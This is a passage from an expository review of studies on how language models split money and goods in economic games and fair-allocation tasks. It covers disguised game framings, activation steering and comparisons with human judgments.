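| The model itself | A person | 50% | 50% |
| A person whom the model advises | An AI | 10% | 10% |
| A person whom the model advises | Another person | 49% | 46% |

The DeepSeek model offers people about half regardless of the stakes and advises people to offer an AI very little. Both patterns have a plausible justification, since people can use the money and may resent a low offer. The fall from 54% to 6% when both players are AIs is harder to justify.

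A high R² doesn't guarantee that a pattern makes sense. The corresponding equation for Gemma 3 has an R² of 0.89, but according to it, Gemma advises a person facing an AI to offer nothing out of $10 and about 86% of $10,000. A user is unlikely to want both pieces of advice. For GPT-5 mini and Mistral 7B, even the full equation explains only 29% and 14% of the variation. The equations were also fitted to the same 16 versions they describe, so they can't predict what would happen if the responder were a charity or a company.

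The models also played the responder, stating the lowest share they would accept. The average minimum was 0.2% for GPT-5 mini and 46.7% for Mistral 7B. Llama 3.2 3B's minimum was at least half whenever a person was on either side, but far lower when it played for itself against another AI. The DeepSeek model advised people to offer an AI about 10%, but its own average minimum as an AI responder facing a person was higher than that.

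Araujo and Uhlig use such thresholds to estimate how much money proposers lose, comparing a proposer's expected earnings with the most it could have earned by making the lowest acceptable offer. They use each model's own average threshold for AI responders and assume 25% for people. By this measure, a proposer who offers a person half earns 50% of the pot instead of a possible 75%, a loss of one third. They conclude that models forgo a large share of the money, especially when facing people. This conclusion depends heavily on the 25% assumption. Güth and Kocher found that, given real rejections, offers of 40% or 50% earn proposers the most. If so, an equal split costs the proposer little or nothing.

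A model's role also limits which studies one can compare. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that most research on how models allocate resources makes the model a planner who divides things among others. The paper instead gives the model a share of its own and compares it with people facing the same cases. A planner can't be selfish because it receives nothing, so an equal division by a planner doesn't predict what the same model will do when its own share is at stake.

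### What people consider appropriate from a machine

Users may expect a language model to divide money differently from how a person would. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate all 11 ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. The dictator was a person for half of the participants and, for the rest, a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought others would find appropriate.

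The equal split had the highest average rating in both groups. But participants rated the eight splits that gave the recipient £7 or less as less appropriate when the model made them. Ratings for the other three splits, which gave £8 or more, did not differ significantly. The equal split was rated about 0.2 lower when the model made it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Since the recipient gets £5 either way, part of the objection must be to the delegation itself.

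In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. They rated it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. They also rated it more appropriate to reject a generous offer, of six or more out of ten, when a model made the offer. Perhaps people are suspicious of a model that offers too much, but the experiment did not test this.

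These results support an equal split as the default when a model divides money for someone else. They give little support to the idea that people want machines to be more generous than they are themselves. They don't show whether the DeepSeek model should have advised such low offers to AI responders, because when a model was the responder, participants rated only its rejections, not the offers it received.

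### Which changes have a reason behind them

Dong and colleagues split every description into *x*, which contains everything that matters to the person evaluating the model, and *z*, which contains the rest, such as whether the proposer is called "Employee 47" or "Player A". If the evaluator has exactly one best response to each *x*, a model that always gives that response must treat any two descriptions with the same *x* identically. If the model's choices change with *z* while *x* stays the same, at least one of those choices is not the best one.

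The argument does not determine what belongs in *x*. An evaluator who cares only about the payoffs in the game would put a recipient's poverty in *z* and count the rancher's gift of $100 as an error. An evaluator who cares about people's total wealth would put the poverty in *x* and might approve of the gift. The same disagreement arises over savings, friendship and whether the other player is a machine, so evaluators have to decide what ought to matter before calling a model inconsistent.

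Some shifts look arbitrary. Some offers changed when a request to answer like a human was repeated, though the repetition gave the proposer no new information. Others changed with the size of the pot. Kimi K1.5 offered 0.5% of a 200-rupee pot, 19% of a 2,000-rupee pot and 0.5% of a 20,000-rupee pot. Larger stakes might justify a smaller share or a larger one, but it is hard to justify a share that rises and then falls as the pot grows. GPT-5.1's dictator gifts also reversed direction, falling from 46% of the smallest pot to 13% of the middle one, then rising to 47% of the largest.

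Dong and colleagues' argument doesn't apply when an evaluator is indifferent between several choices. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, a dictator with a β of exactly 0.5 is equally satisfied with any gift from nothing to half. A model acting for that dictator could let irrelevant words decide between those gifts without making a worse choice. Indifference doesn't justify gifts above half, or the offers Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B made in the ultimatum game. Both models offered well over half on average, and more to people than to machines, although people nearly always accept half.

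## Experiments that hide the game in a new story

Changing the owner, the verb or the recipient still leaves a prompt that reads like an economics experiment. Some researchers have gone further and hidden the game in a new story, such as a sale or a diplomatic meeting, where only the payoffs match the original. A model that splits equally because it recognizes the game should stop doing so when the game is hidden, while a model that follows a stable fairness rule should keep splitting equally unless the new story gives it a reason to divide differently. These stories often do give a reason, because they usually include owners, jobs and customs.

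### The plain game for players and advisers

Cook and colleagues tried this with the dictator game. They tested ten open-weight models from five developers, starting with about 120 runs of the plain game per model. Some prompts addressed the model directly and described a pot to be divided "between us". Others described Players A and B and either told the model it was Player A or asked it to advise Player A.

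| Model | Advises Player A | Is Player A | Divides "between us" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
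| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

These are average offers calculated from the paper's regressions, for prompts that didn't ask for a rationale. Llama 4 Scout offered almost half as a player and almost nothing as an adviser. That looks like a large effect of role, but the adviser prompt in the paper's appendix also ends with a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible. The player prompts contain no such goal, so Scout may simply have followed an instruction. (The main text prints a version without the reminder, which leaves some doubt about what the models read.)

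OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 advised Player A to give away about half. If they had read the reminder, this was poor advice, because Player A would have earned the most by offering nothing. A model could override Player A's goal to help Player B, but a habit of answering "half" is a simpler explanation. The same three models also answered between 50% and 53% as advisers in the pie game, where half is correct. The only model whose answer was far from half in that game was Mistral Small 3.1, which as an adviser suggested a 60/40 split that would leave Player A with the smaller pile.

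The answer format may have encouraged the habit. Every prompt asked for a number between 0.0 and 1.0, so half was also the middle of the scale.

### Comparing the estimates with people

Cook and colleagues report that most of their models dislike inequality more than people do. Their human figures come from *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which pooled 85 estimates of the Fehr-Schmidt penalties from 26 articles. The comparison is easy to get wrong because Cook and colleagues swap the Greek letters that usually stand for the two penalties, while Nunnari and Pozzi keep the standard notation.

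| Penalty per dollar | Usual letter | Letter in Cook and colleagues | People | Eight models | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For being behind | α | β | 0.43 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 3.3 |
| For being ahead | β | α | 0.29 | 1.5 to 3.7 | 0.2 |

The table converts the models' estimates from logarithms and leaves out Gemma 3, whose constant zeros could not be fitted. Cook and colleagues give the human values as −0.86 for ln α and −0.71 for ln β. The first converts to 0.42, which is close to the meta-analysis's penalty for being behind, so they seem to have compared the human penalty for being behind with their models' penalty for being ahead. The second converts to 0.49, which matches neither human average. The human average for being ahead is 0.29, or −1.24 as a logarithm.

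Correcting the pairing raises the eight models' penalties for being ahead from about 4 to 9 times the human average to 5 to 13 times. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), a revised version of the human analysis, used 289 estimates and found slightly higher averages of 0.47 and 0.33, which are still far below the models'.

However, the size of the gap means little, because any penalty above 0.5 for being ahead leads to an equal split. A model with a penalty of 0.6 would make the same best offer as one with a penalty of 3.7. Fehr and Schmidt assigned 0.6 to 40% of people in their original calibration. None of the 85 human estimates exceeds 0.80, and the models' values above 1 come from how tightly their answers cluster around half. The estimate for Llama 4 Scout is very imprecise, with a 95% range from about 0.5 to 14.

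Human estimates also depend on the task. In Nunnari and Pozzi, the unweighted average penalty for being ahead is 0.24 when people choose alone and 0.07 when they play against someone who can respond. If people's dislike of inequality varies this much between tasks, an estimate from one dictator game is a doubtful guide to a model's behavior in other tasks.

### The dictator game as a currency trade

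For their main disguise, Cook and colleagues presented the dictator game as a foreign exchange decision. A trader holds euros and dollars worth $100,000 and may offer them to an institutional buyer at a discount, *p*. The parts of the two scenarios correspond as follows.

| Plain dictator game | Trading story |
|---|---|
| Player A | The trader |
| Player B | The institutional buyer |
| A pot of $100,000 | A currency position worth $100,000 |
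| A offers B the share *p* | The trader offers a discount of *p* |
| B accepts: A gets (1 − *p*) × $100,000 and B gets *p* × $100,000 | The buyer pays (1 − *p*) × $100,000 for the position, and so gains *p* × $100,000 |
| B refuses: A keeps $100,000 | The trader sells at the market price and receives $100,000 |

At a 30% discount, the buyer pays the trader $70,000 for currency worth $100,000 and so gains $30,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader gets the full $100,000 and the buyer gains nothing. On paper, these payoffs match those of the original game.

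But nearly every line of the prompt also changes something else. The opening line gives the money an owner whose job is to make money, while the players in the plain game "must divide" a pot that belongs to nobody. The next line describes an offer of "a portion of this position", which conflicts with the sale of the entire position a sentence later. That line also allows one offer "per trading period", so the two sides may deal again, whereas the plain game has a single round. The word "discount" replaces the offer of a share. The prompt states what the buyer pays but not what the buyer gains, so a model has to infer that someone benefits from a larger *p*.

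The last line is a question about what the trader should choose. That makes the model an adviser, so the trading story should be compared with the plain adviser prompt, not with the player prompts. A version in the appendix adds that the market is volatile, which gives a cautious trader some reason to accept a lower price for a quick sale.

Two other stories also disguise the game. In one, the user has come home from Japan with leftover yen and can sell them at a discount to a best friend or an acquaintance, or exchange them at full value. In the other, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent. The landlord's payoffs match Player A's, but the tenant's situation differs from Player B's because a tenant who refuses has to find a replacement and move out. One of the two landlord prompts also asks how large a reduction the landlord *will* offer, which calls for a prediction.

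| Model | Plain game, as adviser | Yen for an acquaintance | Rent reduction (two versions) | Currency trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 22%, 6% | 6% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 16%, 6% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23%, 23% | 11% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26%, 28% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13%, 12% | 0% |

These figures also come from regressions and are approximate. The last column applies to a position of $201,000 and assumes that the regression used base-10 logarithms, as its standard errors suggest. In one landlord version, three models gave smaller reductions when the rent was higher, so their typical offers were somewhat lower than the table shows.

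Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the trading and yen stories. The new story may have had almost no effect on Scout, which already offered only 1% as an adviser in the plain game. Its drop is large only when compared with the 45% it offered as a player. The paper has no table of offers in the disguised games for the three Mistral models.

OLMo 2 provides the clearest evidence that a story can change a model's answer. It answered about half in every plain version, including the one with a reminder to maximize points, but suggested a discount of only about 6% to the trader. The trading prompt contains no such reminder, so the story moved the answer away from half without an explicit goal.

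### Why offers fell

Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguise works at least partly because it steers models away from the literature on dictator and ultimatum games. They base this on the models' written reasoning, which is weak evidence of what produced an answer. OLMo 2's fall fits their suggestion, but a simpler account could also explain it. OLMo 2 may treat sharing as fair when the money belongs to nobody, but treat a gift to a financial institution as unwarranted.

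People who don't know the literature react similarly. When Hoffman and colleagues described the ultimatum game as a sale, proposers kept more for themselves, although the payoffs were unchanged. The trading story also has a seller and a buyer, and it adds an owner and a professional role. It is hard to think of a fairness rule that would require a currency trader to sell to a bank at half price. A model with a stable concern for fairness might well recommend an offer of zero here, so that offer doesn't show that the model's equal split in the textbook game was insincere or recited.

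Results from the other disguised games also don't show that hiding the link to the literature has a simple effect. The yen story doesn't look like a textbook game, but Phi 4 recommended giving an acquaintance a 53% discount. The user would sell yen for $47 that they could have exchanged for $100, and few people would call that fair. Phi 4 may have recognized the game's structure anyway, or it may tend to answer near the middle of the scale for reasons unrelated to textbook games.

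Gemma 3 moved in the opposite direction. It offered nothing in the plain game and a rent reduction of about 13% in the landlord stories. If its zero was the textbook solution for selfish players, hiding the game might have made it more generous by stopping it from reciting that answer. The model could equally have been drawing on what landlords usually do, since a modest reduction for a good tenant is ordinary. Removing a recited answer does not necessarily lower an offer, because the literature contains both a selfish answer and a generous one.

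Cook and colleagues also designed their stories to increase social distance, which earlier experiments had found to reduce people's generosity. Increasing social distance is a reasonable way to change a preference, but it makes the stories less useful for testing whether models recite. The only direct comparison of social distance found no effect. Replacing the acquaintance with a best friend changed the discount by at most two percentage points in all five models. Social distance may still matter between a friend and an anonymous institution, but the experiment does not favor that explanation over ownership or the trader's job.

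The researchers say they developed the disguises through "substantial trial and error". If they kept revising the stories until offers moved towards zero, the direction of the effect is partly a result of that search. In that case, the experiment shows that some stories can lead most of these models to make selfish offers, but not what an ordinary disguise would do. A researcher who searched for generous offers would probably have found stories that produced them.

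Cook and colleagues also disguised a famous problem that has nothing to do with fairness. In McCall's job-search problem, a worker receives a new wage offer each day and either accepts it permanently or waits for a better one. Many models identified the problem immediately, so the researchers rewrote it as the sale of a financial instrument. They estimated each model's patience on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the disguised version, the job-search wording raised the estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 by 0.46, lowered it for OLMo 2 by 0.52 and left Phi 4 Reasoning Plus unchanged. Knowing the literature could have made one model more patient and another less so, but a theory that allows shifts in either direction is difficult to test, and the researchers accept that there may be other interpretations.

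Giving the models a character usually changed their offers less than putting the game in a story did. Cook and colleagues took descriptions of 60 invented people from a public collection and asked seven models to play the dictator game as each of them. The choice of character accounted for 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and less than 6% in those of the other six. Gemma 3 always gave nothing when it had no character but usually gave something when it had one, so its selfishness in the plain game seems to have been no more stable than the other models' generosity.

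### Steering a model from the inside

Since the models are open-weight, Cook and colleagues could also change their internal calculations. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which outputs a long list of numbers. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words. One opened with "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and the other with "You are a fair and equitable agent", and both continued with the trading story. Subtracting the second prompt's numbers from the first's gives a direction, Δ, that should represent the difference between self-interest and fairness.

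To steer a model, they added a multiple of this direction while it was answering. If layer *k* normally turns the previous output g(k−1) into

g(k) = f[g(k−1)],

the steered version calculates f[g(k−1) + sΔ] instead. A positive *s* should make the model more self-interested, and a negative *s* should make it fairer.

The direction had only a slight effect in the trading story, where most offers were already low, but a considerable effect in the plain dictator game. Higher values of *s* moved offers towards zero in Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 2, and negative values moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3, which never gave anything in the plain game, offered an equal split when *s* was extreme.

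A direction found in one story therefore works in another. This is some evidence that the models represent the two decisions in a related way, which would be surprising if each answer were memorized separately. But it isn't strong evidence for a fairness rule. The direction comes from the contrast between "rationally optimizing" and "fair and equitable", not from the contrast between the trading story and the plain game. In writing about economics, the word "rational" often appears near the selfish solution and "fair" near an equal split, so pushing a model along this direction might just make it reproduce theory instead of experimental results. The paper also doesn't report the effect of adding a random direction of the same size, so some of the movement could come from any disturbance to the model.

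In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found a direction in Llama 3 8B that controlled the choice between cooperating and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. By fixing its strength at one of the model's 32 layers, they could move the model smoothly from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. They included random directions as a control.

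They also changed the prompt one element at a time, which shows more about the effect of disguising a game. Three larger models, Llama 3 70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, cooperated in all 50 rounds when asked only to name an action, although the prompt included a statement that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels stopped this, but removing the game's name, removing the statement about the equilibrium, or rescaling the payoffs did not.

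Removing the famous name did not end cooperation, as it should have if cooperation had depended on the name. The labels mattered more, perhaps because "defect" sounds like a betrayal, much as "steal" does in the dictator game. The labels are also so closely tied to the prisoner's dilemma that they might have identified it without the name, so the experiment doesn't entirely rule out recognition. Step-by-step reasoning also weakened the effect. With the original labels, Llama 3 70B switched to defecting almost every time when the prompt asked it to reason first.

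Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a mechanism triggered by words, not a lack of competence, keeps the models from playing the equilibrium, but their results make this doubtful. In 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, none of the models settled into constant cooperation on a dilemma, but they didn't play well either. Qwen2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games and Llama 3 70B in none. Removing the loaded words removed a bias but didn't show that the models could reliably work out an equilibrium. The steering experiment used Llama 3 8B, which nearly always defected in the ordinary game, so it is less certain that the same direction controls the models that always cooperated.

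### Changing the setting while the payoffs stay visible

The earlier *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) combined four two-player games with five settings to separate the effects of structure and story. It ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. The settings were a summit between heads of state, a meeting between two chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends.

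All four games offer a choice between cooperating and defecting. Defecting always earns more in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earns more in prisoner's delight, and the better choice in stag hunt and snowdrift depends on what the other player does. A model that responds to payoffs should therefore change its answer between games, while one that responds only to the story should change it between settings.

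Lorè and Heydari measured how much each game and each setting contributed to predicting a model's choices. For GPT-4, the average game contributed about three times as much as the average setting. For Llama 2, games contributed only slightly more than settings. For GPT-3.5, settings contributed about three times as much as games, although neither predicted its choices well.

GPT-4 departed from its average in the chat between friends, where it always cooperated, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Its explanations mentioned the value of a long-term relationship, although the game in the prompt had none. The friends were also trying to reach a compromise, so friendship was not the only reason to cooperate. GPT-4's explanations also often treated other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma. A model can evidently respond to a famous game when the prompt describes a different one, and a tester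 who only counted how often it named the correct game would miss this.

These models are now several generations old, and the study's settings named a context but did little to hide the game. The system prompt described the meeting, and the user's message then listed the payoffs in points, so any model that had seen a payoff table in training could identify the task as a game.

### Thousands of generated stories

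In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) removed the payoff table and had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 prisoner's dilemma stories for each combination of ten topics, two worlds (real or imaginary) and three relationships (allies, enemies or neutral parties). Each of the 6,000 stories ended in a choice between A and B. The researchers gave the generator summaries of earlier stories and told it not to repeat them. They then presented every story twice to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, swapping the letters the second time.

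Cooperation depended heavily on the topic. Llama cooperated in 75% of stories about global politics in the 21st century and 26% of those about sport. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral parties 61% and with enemies 44%. Whether the world was real or imaginary made almost no difference on average, because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, for example, GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one. A researcher who tested only a handful of these stories could have found GPT-4o very cooperative or mostly uncooperative, depending on which ones they chose.

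The models often recognized the game, and their explanations sometimes named the prisoner's dilemma. Robinson and Burden found that choices varied just as much when the game was named. This is evidence against models reciting one fixed answer as soon as they identify a game. It also means that a story can change the answer even when it fails to hide the game.

Some of the variation probably comes from the payoffs. The generator had the payoff table but was told not to state it, so the stories describe outcomes in words. In the paper's printed example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both choose strict conditions, they achieve moderate success and a sense of accomplishment. If only the World Bank switches to flexible conditions, it gains "a short-term reputation boost". For the story to be a prisoner's dilemma,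 the boost has to be worth more to the Bank than the success and good relations it gives up. Many readers would think it was worth less. In that case, cooperating is the better choice when the partner cooperates, and a model that picks it has made no sacrifice.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between allies and enemies. An ally's loss is usually also bad for the player, while an enemy's loss may be welcome. Robinson and Burden told the models to ignore future consequences, but a player can still have a present interest in an ally's success. Their results show how strongly a story influences these models, but they are weaker evidence of inconsistency because the numbers behind the stories were the same only for the generator.

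Swapping the letters is a cleaner change. It altered the decision in 15% of stories for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o, usually by reducing cooperation when the cooperative option came second. The models' behavior therefore depended partly on the layout of the question, even when they had a rich story to respond to.

### Measuring whether the disguise worked

Cook and colleagues don't report how often their models identified the dictator game inside the currency trade, so a change in offers could mean that the disguise worked or that the models recognized the game but followed a different norm suggested by the new story. In August 2026, Rada and Lisý published *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, a study of board games that measured both recognition and play. They disguised tic-tac-toe in four ways and had nine models play 100 games of each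 version against a perfect opponent.

The mildest disguise left out the game's name and replaced X and O with B and W. In another, players took turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that added to 15 won. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers can be arranged in a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add to 15. A harder version added 5 to every number, so the winning total became 30. The last version was a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, with each jump length available to only one player.

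The table gives the share of moves that were optimal, excluding positions where every move was equally good. It also gives the share of summaries of the model's reasoning that named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Good moves, ordinary game | Numbers plus 5: good moves (named the game) | River story: good moves (named the game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 79% (42%) | 84% (48%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 78% (54%) | 84% (74%) |
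| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% (26%) | 70% (19%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 97% (58%) | 95% (86%) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95% | 99% (63%) | 72% (44%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% (41%) | 100% (76%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 100% (44%) | 99% (71%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 96% | 94% (28%) | 96% (76%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% (83%) | 100% (98%) |

When the numbers were raised by 5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries but played slightly better than in the ordinary game, so it evidently didn't need to name the game to play it well. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models' remaining mistakes come mostly from faulty reasoning during play, not from faulty memory.

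The river story fits that conclusion less well. Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, the two models that named the game least often, played much worse there. Across all nine models, those that named it more often tended to play better. Recognition may help, or models that understand a difficult story may be more likely both to notice the resemblance and to choose good moves. The published figures are averages for each model, so they don't show whether a model played better when it named the game. A model can also recognize the game without naming it, so the true recognition rates may be higher than reported.

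The disguised version of a game can also be well known. Several models played the version with numbers from 1 to 9 better than ordinary tic-tac-toe, and GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5.2 made no mistakes in it. Rada and Lisý point out that the magic square is a well-known puzzle that was probably in the models' training data. Adding 5 to each number made the game much harder to recognize, although the calculation was nearly the same.

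The models also produced more text per move when the game was disguised. Flash Lite produced about 2,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per move in the ordinary game and 8,800 in the river story, while GPT-5.4 went from about 800 to 3,600. The models may have used much of the extra text to translate the story back into a familiar board. If so, a model allowed to reason at length might recognize a disguised game that it would miss when answering immediately. Cook and colleagues found no such pattern in the trading story. Two Phi 4 models trained to reason offered less than the ordinary Phi 4 in that story, but they had also offered less in the plain game.

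The second board game, Nim, was even harder to hide. In the ordinary version, players remove stones from piles, and whoever takes the last stone loses. Rada and Lisý rewrote it with light bulbs to dim, with stones to add instead of remove, and with characters escaping from danger. Most models named Nim in around 90% or more of summaries. For the version with added stones, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named Nim only 76% and 71% of the time but still played almost perfectly.

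Results from retold board games are easier to interpret than results from retold division games. Replacing the tic-tac-toe board with a river doesn't change which moves are good, because both players still want to win and the story can't give either of them a better claim to victory. A model that plays worse in the new story is therefore making mistakes. In a division game, the story can change how strong each player's claim is, so a model that gives less may be responding correctly to a different situation.

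## Evidence from allocation tasks that are not textbook games

Researchers can also avoid famous answers by not using famous games. Some give a model several goods, a table of what each good is worth to each person, and a request to distribute the goods fairly. If the values are random, the model has no published result to repeat. It often can't answer "half each" either, because the goods can't be split.

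### Sharing out goods with random values

In *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah gave allocation problems to the 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The random problems had two to eight people and five times as many goods as people, and each person scored every good from 0 to 10. The researchers also used 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website that divides goods for its users, who each spread 1,000 points over the goods. Most of these cases had three people and six goods.

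The researchers measured how close each allocation came to three standards: envy-freeness up to one good, Nash welfare and total value. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if, whenever someone prefers another person's bundle to their own, removing some single good from that bundle would end the preference. Total value is the sum of the values people place on their own bundles. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of those values, so it is zero if anyone gets nothing they value.

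An ordinary algorithm that maximizes Nash welfare gave the best balance of fairness and total value. Claude came closest to it, reaching about 99% of the highest possible total in the random problems and 95% in the Spliddit cases. Claude's allocations were also fairer than those of an algorithm that maximizes only total value. GPT-4o and Gemini generally did worse than a simple procedure in which people take turns picking a good. Their scores partly reflect poor calculation, since the prompt allowed only the answer, and it is hard to assign 40 goods to eight people without writing out any steps.

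A smaller test, with two people and two objects, made the calculation trivial. Person 1 scored each object 1, while Person 2 gave both objects the same score, which varied. The table shows how often each model gave one object to each person in 50 runs.

| Person 2's score for each object | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 22% | 0% |
| 3 | 54% | 0% | 0% |
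| 5 | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Claude and Gemini gave both objects to one person whenever the scores differed by more than a little, although the prompt asked for the fairest allocation. Cookson and colleagues conclude that these two models heavily favor the largest total. A model that had carried over a habit of equal splits from the money games would have given each person one object every time.

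But the paper's full results, in which both people's scores vary, don't fit a stable rule of that kind. Gemini never gave each person one object when Person 1 scored the objects 1 and Person 2 scored them 2, but it always did when the scores were swapped. Claude gave each person one object in 12% of runs when the scores were 2 and 3, and in 92% when they were 3 and 2. A fairness rule wouldn't depend on which person is called Person 1. Using a task with no famous answer removes one explanation of a model's choice, but the layout of the prompt can still affect that choice.

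### Objects, heirlooms and machines

Cookson and colleagues used the same numbers in three stories, in which people divided objects, siblings divided heirlooms after their father's death, or teams in an engineering firm divided machines. The story made no noticeable difference to any of the larger models' scores, except that the heirloom version slightly improved Claude's and Gemini's fairness and Nash welfare in the random problems.

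This contrasts with the money games, where a new story often changed the answer a lot. The difference may arise because the allocation prompt includes a table of what every good is worth to every person, which seems to supply everything that matters. In a dictator game, a model has to work out from the story who has a claim to the money and who needs it. Another possible reason is that the model receives nothing itself in the allocation task, so a story can't make selfishness seem more or less acceptable.

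Neither reason is enough by itself. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents also had explicit numbers and no stake in the outcome, yet they divided grapefruit and avocados very differently when the numbers measured health instead of taste. Those stories gave people a reason to treat the numbers differently, whereas the difference between an heirloom and a machine is less clear, and each story was only a sentence or two long. Every version also asked for a fair allocation at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, which may have outweighed the other details. Cookson and colleagues suggest that a longer description might have an effect, such as one that mentions rivalry between the siblings.

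The heirloom story could also have changed the allocations without changing the average scores, which measure how fair and efficient an allocation is but not who receives what. For example, the story could have led a model to favor a different sibling.

Even a true null result would not necessarily reflect well on the models. An engineering firm has good reason to put each machine where it is most useful, while a family may care more that nobody feels cheated. A model that treats the two alike is consistent, but it may have ignored a relevant difference. The smaller models did respond slightly to the machine story, but the total value of their allocations fell, when a firm would want it to rise.

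### Ten problems that people had answered

Random problems have no human answers to compare with, but Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, used ten problems from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe published in 2007. In each problem, the respondent divides up to six goods, sometimes with a little money, between two or three people, and may leave goods unassigned. Hosseini and Khanna gave each problem 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered freely and then converted its own answer into a fixed format.

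One problem has four goods and three people. The table gives the value each person places on their own share.

| Value to the three people | People who proposed it | Model that gave it most often |
|---|---|---|
| 45 / 45 / 45 | 32.6% | None |
| 48 / 60 / 52 | 28.1% | Claude (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
| 48 / 40 / 52 | 18.4% | Gemini (29%) |
| 48 / 20 / 97 | 7.9% | Llama (69%) |

GPT-4o proposed the perfectly equal division once in 100 runs, and the other models never did. Hosseini and Khanna describe this as a lack of alignment with human preferences. It isn't obviously a fault, however, because the equal division that some people chose gives all three recipients less (45 each, rather than 48, 60 and 52).

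The same pattern appears in all ten problems. An answer can meet several of the standards in this table, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Who answered | Smallest gap between best-off and worst-off | No envy | Best for the worst-off | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
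| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

Most models split about equally in the dictator game, but on this questionnaire they produce equal outcomes much less often than people do. The questionnaire and its results had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training, but they clearly weren't repeating the most popular human answers.

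The problems with money give more direct evidence about the habit of equal splitting. In one of them, giving each of three people a particular good produces values of 45, 40 and 45, with 5 units of money left to distribute. Giving all 5 to the second person leaves everyone with 45 without reducing the total value. Of the human respondents, 55.1% found this solution, while it appeared in 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's.

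Hosseini and Khanna also wrote new problems in which money could make everyone equally well off. When the people valued the goods identically, every model except GPT-4o split the money equally, so those who had received more valuable goods stayed better off. One would expect this from a model that had learned "divide money equally" as a phrase or a procedure instead of as a way to make people equally well off. The equal split could also be a shortcut to avoid adding up the bundles.

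### Writing an answer and choosing one

Models may have failed to propose equal divisions because they didn't prefer them or because they couldn't find them. To test which, Hosseini and Khanna had the models choose from a menu of four or five allocations for each of five problems. Most of the options were taken from the answers people gave most often.

GPT-4o chose the equal division in more than 60% of runs in every problem, and Claude did so in more than 70% in all but one. In the problem with four goods, both chose 45 for each person more than 80% of the time, although the menu included the division that was better for all three people. GPT-4o had proposed the equal division in only 1 of 100 runs of the same problem. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose the equal division.

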